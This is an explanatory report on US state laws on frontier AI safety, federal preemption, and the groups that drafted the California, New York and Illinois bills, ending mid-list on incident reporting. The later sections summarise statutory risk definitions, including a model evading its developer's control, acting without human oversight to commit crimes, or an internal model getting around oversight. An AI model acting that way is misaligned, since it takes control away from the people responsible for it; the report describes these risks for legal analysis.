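# AI Safety Organizations, State AI Laws and the Fight over Federal Preemption in the United States

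## Who may regulate AI in the United States

Artificial intelligence has no single regulator in the United States. Congress can regulate AI companies nationwide, and each state can regulate those that do business there. Since 2024, a number of nonprofits mainly worried that advanced AI could cause death or damage on a very large scale have put much of their effort into the states. California, New York and Illinois now have laws aimed at that danger. The Trump administration, much of the technology industry and some members of Congress want federal law to displace such state laws partly or entirely, which is called preemption. The dispute is about how much Congress should preempt and what, if anything, should replace the displaced state rules.

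### How federal law displaces state law

States can legislate without federal permission. Their "police power", a general power to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their residents, covers AI companies just as it covers restaurants and hospitals. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, however, federal law overrides, or "preempts", state law that conflicts with it. Preemption is an ordinary part of American business law. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists drugs, banking, air transport and car safety among the areas that preemption shapes.

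Congress can expressly preempt state law with a statutory clause that sets out what states may not do. If a statute has no such clause, or the clause does not cover the state law in question, a court may still find that the statute's structure and purpose imply preemption. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both the federal and state rules, or when it could obey both but the state rule would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that courts infer that Congress left states no room to regulate it. Nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals are two such fields.

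In all these cases judges ask what Congress intended, and the answers are hard to predict. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' police power, and at other times has decided preemption cases without mentioning that presumption. Many statutes contain a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law the statute leaves alone, but even this may not protect those laws. The federal car safety act has a savings clause for common-law liability, and in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Court relied on it to hold that the act's express preemption clause did not reach a lawsuit against a carmaker. The Court then held that the federal safety scheme displaced the lawsuit by implication. A promise in a federal AI bill to spare certain state laws may therefore protect them somewhat less than its wording suggests.

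Congress can also influence state law by attaching conditions to federal grants, which states may decline. In the 1980s, it withheld a small share of highway funds from states that refused to adopt a drinking age of 21, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress must state the condition clearly, the condition must bear some relation to the purpose of the grant, and the sum must not be so large that a state has no real choice. Unlike preemption, a grant condition leaves the state's law in force. Companies must still obey that law, but the state may lose federal money for keeping it.

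The federal money at issue in AI policy is mostly the $42.5 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which funds the building of internet connections. A December 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to withhold some of this money from states whose AI laws the department judged onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Whether a President may add a condition that Congress did not write is a separate legal question.

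### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Express clauses vary in how much power they take from the states, and the AI debate has names for the main designs. Suppose a federal law gave AI companies 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and one state gave them only three. Suppose the state also protected employees who warn the public of dangers, a matter the federal law did not address.

Under floor preemption, the federal rule is a minimum and displaces only weaker state rules. The three-day deadline stays in force because it is more protective. The federal statute on electronic fund transfers, for example, displaces inconsistent state laws, but a state law does not count as inconsistent if it gives consumers greater protection.

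Ceiling preemption makes the federal rule the only standard, so the three-day deadline would no longer apply. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for instance, bars states from imposing requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. California imposed extra rules on slaughterhouses, and in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) the Supreme Court held that the federal act displaced them, even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both sets. A ceiling that covered all of AI safety would also displace the whistleblower protection.

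One-to-one preemption displaces state rules only on subjects that federal law itself regulates. If a federal law set a deadline but had no whistleblower rule, it would override a state's deadline and leave the state's whistleblower rule in force. The nearest model is railroad safety, which states may regulate until a federal rule "covers" the subject. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), the Supreme Court considered each subject separately. It held that federal speed limits preempted the claim that a train had been going too fast, but it allowed the claim that the crossing lacked adequate warning devices to proceed.

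A moratorium bans states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years and puts no federal rules in their place. In the example, the company would then have no deadline. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a partial parallel. Congress largely deregulated domestic air travel and barred states from making laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier" so that they could not undo the policy. Unlike a moratorium, this ban has no end date. It also left federal safety regulation of aircraft in place, which is the most important difference for a comparison with AI. A moratorium would still have to take the same legal form as the airline ban. Congress may regulate private parties but may not give orders to state legislatures, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as giving airlines a right to be free of certain state rules.

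### Two families of state AI law

State AI laws divide roughly into laws on frontier developers and laws on uses. Frontier laws apply to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems. They address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large property damage. A model usually counts as frontier if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Three states have such laws, and others have tried to pass them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. A Republican wrote the bill, which cleared a House committee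 without dissent but died in the state Senate.

Laws on uses regulate what people and businesses do with AI, whoever built it. New York City forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers cloned voices. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, delayed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower duty to tell people when AI plays a part in decisions such as those about jobs and housing. Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are a growing subject of legislation. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes regulating them as a safer option for state legislators, because the December 2025 order exempts child safety measures.

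Some measures do not fit neatly into one family. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, so it regulates how companies build models but has little to do with preventing catastrophes. Utah's frontier bill also contained a child protection plan for large chatbots.

The frontier laws are a small share of state AI legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a similar count of more than 1,000 bills by late April of that year, but notes that this count includes commemorative resolutions and proposals for study groups.

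AI safety organizations work mainly on the frontier laws. They focus on whether developers, before and after releasing a very capable model, test it for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft and tell the government when something goes wrong. Rules about hiring software do little to address these concerns.

A broad federal ban on state AI laws puts AI safety organizations on the same side as people who care mainly about hiring software, deepfakes or children's chatbots, because a ban defined by the technology covers laws on cloned voices as well as laws on catastrophic risk. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, judged that the moratorium before Congress that year would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to.

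A narrower preemption clause can displace one family of state laws and largely spare the other. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states would keep their authority over models already in use (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Most laws on uses would therefore survive, but the frontier laws would not survive in their present form. The office of Lori Trahan, the draft's Democratic co-author, said that the bill would "federalize" them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The labor federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen were among the draft's early critics, even though it would spare most of the state laws they support.

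### Federal policy since January 2025

For a little over a year, the federal government had rules for frontier developers under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarizes the order's aim as ensuring the safety and security of AI systems and protecting Americans from their potential risks. Among other things, the order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and it used the threshold of 10^26 operations that the state laws later adopted.

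An executive order is an instruction from a President to the agencies, and the next President can withdraw it with a signature. Donald Trump withdrew his predecessor's order on AI on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Within days he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a national plan to strengthen American leadership in AI. A later order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the change in policy as "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers.

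No statute replaced the old order. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017, but the Congressional Research Service found that fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense bills, and none gave an agency broad authority over how companies develop or use AI. Congress did legislate on one use in 2025, when it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against intimate deepfakes. In March 2026 the White House issued a framework asking Congress for a national AI law. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, states that the framework changed no legal duties. Saxena reports that no bill from the bipartisan House package had reached a floor vote by mid-September.

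The administration has since taken more interest in the security of frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to work with the private sector on AI security. Under the order, developers may voluntarily submit new models for classified testing and give the government up to thirty days of exclusive access before release.

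This gap in federal law weakens the case for preemption, because a state frontier law can hardly conflict with a federal frontier rule that does not exist, and it is difficult to say that Congress has occupied a field it has not regulated. Opponents of the state laws therefore need a new act of Congress, or must rely on pressure through grants and on lawsuits on other grounds. One such ground is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates commerce between the states. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists challenges on this ground among the tasks of a Justice Department unit set up in January 2026.

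### Timeline

Most of the federal dates below come from Broadband Breakfast. The first reports of the defense-bill attempt come from the Center for American Progress, and the election result comes from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of the largest AI models.
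- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the first state law on the development of frontier models.
- November 17, 2025: Reports appear that House Republican leaders may add preemption to the annual defense bill; the attempt later fails.
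- December 11, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, directed against state AI laws.
- December 19, 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, the state's frontier law.
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect in California.
- March 20, 2026: The White House publishes its legislative framework for a single national standard.
- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.
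- July 23, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier developers.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win majorities in both chambers of the next Congress.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan publishes an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act with floor preemption.

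## How AI safety groups came to write and pass state bills

The state frontier laws all descend from a California bill that never took effect. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and a sponsor is an outside organization that proposes the bill or helps to draft it, finds supporters and argues for it in committee. A nonprofit with only a few employees can therefore play a large part in writing a state law.

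### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. Wiener drew heavily on President Biden's executive order. He wanted to prevent what the bill called critical harms, such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. Crimes a model committed on its own also counted if they did harm on that scale.

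The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's main duties in *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for legislators that June. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and misuse, and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a model covered by the bill. The committee called such assessments the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect, and noted that developers already claimed to do much of this.

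The bill also let the attorney general seek penalties if a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat offense. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those caps come to about $10 million and $30 million.

In August 2024 Wiener softened the bill after advice from industry. He dropped a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models. He also removed the threat of perjury charges and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

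These changes won over some of the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) lists Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the bill's supporters, along with Elon Musk and the newspaper's editorial board. Anthropic said only that the bill was good on balance. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies also backed the bill, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI.

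OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such policy should be set at the federal level, according to Fortune (2024). Prominent California Democrats also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that no amount of adjustment could fix the bill and that the country needed a national approach to avoid fragmented regulation. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the Chamber of Progress, also lists the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities, as an opponent that called the requirements technically infeasible.

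Other critics doubted that the danger was real. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, asked KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, whether startups should be hiring lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replied that people could support SB 1047 without finding science-fiction scenarios plausible. No model had yet caused a harm of the kind the bill described, so legislators had to decide whether to regulate before one did.

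The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any rules should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. He accepted that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and did not adopt his allies'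 argument that the matter should be left to the federal government.

Wiener thought the veto message was contradictory because it faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In the joint statement *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, he added that he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. He also said he would work with the governor's experts on a new bill.

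### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published the final version in June 2025.

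The experts put most weight on getting information out of the companies, which know the most about their own models. They compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They recommended that developers report serious incidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily. They also favored independent evaluation and protection for employees who warn of dangers, even when no law has been broken. On the question that had troubled Newsom, they advised legislators to combine several measures of a model's importance and to make the thresholds easy to update.

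Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January and rebuilt it around the report. Its main requirement was now that developers publish an explanation of how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and the state would hold them to it. A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that an earlier draft still contained several of the stronger ideas from SB 1047. Wiener had dropped most of them by September.

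| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, summer 2025 draft | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must publish its reasoning | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer must disclose whether it has it | No specific duty |
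| Test for the heaviest duties, besides 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | 10 to 30 percent of computing cost | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The committee attributed the cuts to opponents' concerns. It also lists the removal of whistleblower protection for contractors, including the outside testers whom developers hire to probe their models. The final bill also preempted regulation of frontier models by California's cities and counties, though AI safety groups have since defended the law itself against federal preemption. Another change slightly widened the law's reach by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that makes a risk catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50.

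Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not explain very well why he signed SB 53. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its revenue test exempts smaller companies, including any that build dangerous models. The California Chamber of Commerce, the technology lobby TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to this exemption. They quoted a warning in the expert report against thresholds based on company size, and named the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of a small firm with a powerful model. Wiener did respond to the call for adaptability by having a state department recommend new definitions every year. But the larger difference between the bills is in what companies must do. SB 1047 would have barred them from releasing certain models, while SB 53 requires them to describe their precautions and follow them.

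The three trade groups moved from opposing the bill outright to "oppose unless amended", and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Anthropic told the committee that it preferred federal rules on frontier safety to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI development would continue without a consensus in Washington. It also praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Several leading developers already did most of what SB 53 required, it noted, and a law could stop them from abandoning these practices as competition grew.

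OpenAI's role is less clear. fundsforNGOs, a news site for nonprofits, reported that Calvin, by then at Encode, accused the company of trying to weaken the bill by having developers count as compliant if they already followed federal safety agreements or international frameworks. The final law includes a stricter version of that idea, under which California's emergency services office may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's incident reporting rule, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict.

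The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7 on September 12, 2025, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53*. The Senate had approved an earlier version 37 to 0 and accepted the changes 29 to 8. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly one year after his veto.

### The groups behind the bills

The groups that draft and sponsor these bills are small, and several of the people in them have worked together before.

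**Encode** has worked on every state frontier law. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, as a network of student volunteers. In a May 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said the volunteers' energy was hard to turn into results, so Encode began to bring together groups that already had something at stake, such as parents, actors and religious conservatives. It now lists ten staff, including co-executive directors Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen and general counsel Calvin. Encode names the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Archewell Foundation among its funders. It does not accept money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at the top AI companies. It formally sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, and says it helped pass the New York and Illinois laws. According to his Encode biography, Billen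 has also worked on the campaign against a federal moratorium and on the federal law on intimate deepfakes.

**The Center for AI Safety Action Fund** is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The center is best known for a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Varun Krovi, a former congressional chief of staff, runs the fund, according to the fund's *Action Fund Team*. The fund sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53.

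**The Secure AI Project** took its place. Nick Beckstead founded it around the beginning of 2025 and leads it. In *About Me* (2025), Beckstead lists his earlier jobs as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, chief executive of the Future Fund, and program officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The Future Fund was the grant-making arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and closed when the exchange collapsed in 2022. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 and later helped shape the Illinois bill. The Center for AI Safety did not sponsor SB 53, but two of its former staff members, Beckstead at the Secure AI Project and Calvin at Encode, worked for groups that did.

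**Economic Security California Action**, which sponsored both California bills, is not an AI safety organization in this report's sense. It is a state arm of the Economic Security Project, a national group known for its work on guaranteed income. Its director, Teri Olle, argued for SB 1047 mostly as a check on large technology companies. "It is long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable", she said in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The unions and consumer groups that supported the bills had similar concerns about corporate power.

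Two larger national organizations matter more in Washington than in the drafting of state bills. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and Pentagon official, launched Americans for Responsible Innovation in March 2024 with Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur. Carson is its president and Gastfriend its executive director. They present it as nonpartisan and independent of the technology industry. The group lobbies for federal AI bills and for export controls on advanced chips. It has helped the state laws mainly by defending them against the moratorium. In 2025 it gathered statements from national figures who opposed the moratorium, organized petitions and arranged for state lawmakers to speak to the press.

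The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, became widely known in March 2023 for an open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their largest models for six months. Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, publicly supported SB 1047, and the institute is officially listed as a supporter of SB 53. It also funds Encode, so it has helped pay for drafting state bills in addition to lobbying under its own name.

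When Encode says it helped pass a law, its contribution is hard to measure, as any lobbying group's would be, because unions, parents' groups, legislators and AI companies also worked on these bills. The sponsors' role is best documented in California, where legislative committees name them in bill analyses.

### New York: the governor's rewrite

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June, three months before California passed SB 53. This version was closer to SB 1047 and barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

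The bill then needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. New York governors often sign a bill as passed in return for the legislature's promise to change it in its next session through a "chapter amendment." Technology companies lobbied against the RAISE Act through the autumn, and Hochul proposed replacing almost all of its text with language modeled on California's new law.

Hochul got most of what she had asked for in the final agreement. The agreement dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, replaced the test based on computing costs with California's $500 million revenue test, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Developers must also describe their precautions "in detail". The sponsors gained a new office in the state's Department of Financial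 Services to oversee the law, funded by the large developers.

They had good reason to accept, because the bill would have died if Hochul had not signed it by the end of the year, and a refusal could have left New York without a law. The concessions they won also went further than California's law, and an office with its own funding could last longer than a larger fine that the state might never impose. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws, and legislators introduced the amendments in January 2026.

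OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the result. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said the California and New York laws "should inspire Congress to build on them".

### Illinois: the return of the audit

Advocates of AI regulation were preparing model bills for state lawmakers ahead of the 2026 legislative sessions, according to Pluribus News' *Outside groups prep AI regulation push amid tech, Trump opposition*. By then, Illinois legislators could start from two existing laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says Illinois' Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, has "substantially the same core requirements" as those laws. The bill also requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement California had dropped twice, when SB 1047 was vetoed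 and when SB 53 was amended. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first in the country to mandate such audits for large AI developers.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project urged legislators to pass the bill and said that setting "rules of the road" for AI was among the most important issues they could take up (NPR Illinois, *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues” this session*, 2026).

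Most of the objections concerned the audits. Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group for startups, said that no company in the United States had a credential to audit frontier models. Wisor replied that there were ways to audit the models, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor.

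Lawmakers amended the bill the following week to specify who could carry out an audit, what it should cover and how to protect confidential business information. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the changes followed requests from the state's emergency management agency and the Secure AI Project, among others. Anthropic had also sought amendments. TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This is a fair criticism, because Illinois was creating demand for a profession that hardly existed. SB 53's summer draft had addressed the same difficulty by allowing until 2030 for auditors to appear.

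OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favor. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be federal, but now presented a state bill as a step toward a national standard focused on the most capable models, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The article also quotes Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, on "how modest many of these requirements still are" compared with the scale of the technology.

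The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 22, 2026, as *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* reports. The House vote was 110 to 0, and *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* (Berlinger and Correa, 2026) dates it to May 27. Governor JB Pritzker had signed the bill by mid-July.

### Bills that failed, and bills about auditors

Some state bills supported by AI safety advocates have not passed. Utah's Republican-written HB 286 failed after the White House opposed it. A frontier AI bill in Michigan has not become law either. All three states that have enacted such laws had Democratic governors and legislatures at the time, although Republicans voted for some of the bills.

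Two other California bills address the shortage of qualified auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would let the state approve private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to assess whether a developer's risk controls are adequate. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have AI auditors enroll with a state agency, to which the public could report misconduct. Such measures would partly answer Curran's complaint about his neighbor. They would also raise an old problem from financial auditing, since an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has some reason to please the developer.

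### What the successful bills have in common

Each enacted law lets a developer set its own safety standard, then requires the developer to publish and follow it. None forbids the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The two legislatures that tried to forbid such releases, in California and New York, both passed bills that did so, but the governors blocked the bans. The enacted duties fall mostly on the largest developers, several of which had already adopted similar practices voluntarily.

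That helps to explain how the positions of the companies changed.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Trade groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Good on balance, after amendments | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Supported | Sought changes, according to Encode's Calvin | Some opposed, others wanted amendments |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Supported the law as signed | Supported the law as signed | Industry lobbied against it |
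| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Testified in support | Testified in support | Objected to the audits |

Each enacted law was supported by at least one leading developer. This weakened the claim that the rules were unworkable, but it also gives some support to the suspicion that legislators had removed whatever developers would have objected to most. Revanur concedes part of this. She told Qureshi that many companies already submitted safety plans, and that she values the laws mainly because they give well-resourced states the capacity to regulate, which those states could use quickly if AI advanced and Congress did nothing.

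Revanur also argues that SB 1047 had to fail so that SB 53 could succeed, and that each state's law makes a stronger one easier to pass elsewhere. The first claim is plausible, since the veto led directly to the expert report, which led to a bill Newsom could sign. The evidence for the second is mixed. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California's, and Illinois added audits. But Hochul also used California's law as the template for cutting back the RAISE Act, removing its ban on dangerous releases and reducing its penalties by nine-tenths.

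## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

The three frontier laws share most of their definitions and many whole sentences. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 1, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It includes the amendments that Governor Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

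| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
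| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, for each new model | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident that endangers life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower rights | Yes, for employees who work on these risks | None in this law | Yes, with wider cover through a general statute |
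| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly for large developers, from 2028 |
| Rulemaking power | Only to recognize federal reporting rules | General | No general power |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who can sue for fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
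| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |

### Who and what the laws cover

The count of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a very large company is a large frontier developer, while an independent laboratory with an equally capable model and $400 million in revenue is not.

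To count as catastrophic, a risk must be large enough and must arise in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. Other disasters do not count, however large. For example, the definition would probably exclude a blackout that killed hundreds of people because a model gave bad advice to the engineers running a power grid.

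The laws also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already publicly available in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The enacted Illinois law sets its property threshold at $1 billion, the same as New York's. Some secondary accounts put it at $1 million, which may be a confusion with the maximum fine for a first violation.

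### The safety framework

The frontier AI framework that a large developer must publish and follow has to cover ten subjects. Among other things, the developer must explain:

- how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, and how it tests for them
- what safeguards it applies when they have
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
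- how it uses outside evaluators
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight

The developer decides almost everything in its framework. Two companies could both comply even if one treats a model as dangerous once it gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and the other only once it helps a trained virologist. But if a developer promises in its framework to hold back a model that crosses its threshold, the promise becomes enforceable, and breaking it can lead to a fine.

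The developer must review its framework every year and may revise it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No state office has to approve the revision. A company under pressure from a competitor could therefore lawfully weaken a safeguard, but it would have to do so publicly.

New York requires companies to write detailed frameworks, which could help its attorney general act against a company whose framework is vague. The requirement is untested because the law is not yet in force.

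### The report on each new model

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

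Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. They can put these in a system card, the technical document many companies already publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check claims more easily.

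Developers may publish the report on the day they release the model. The laws don't let any official delay a release because the report is poor. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted report for five years.

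A separate rule forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. The rule matters because much of the system relies on companies describing themselves.

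### Incidents and internal risks

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
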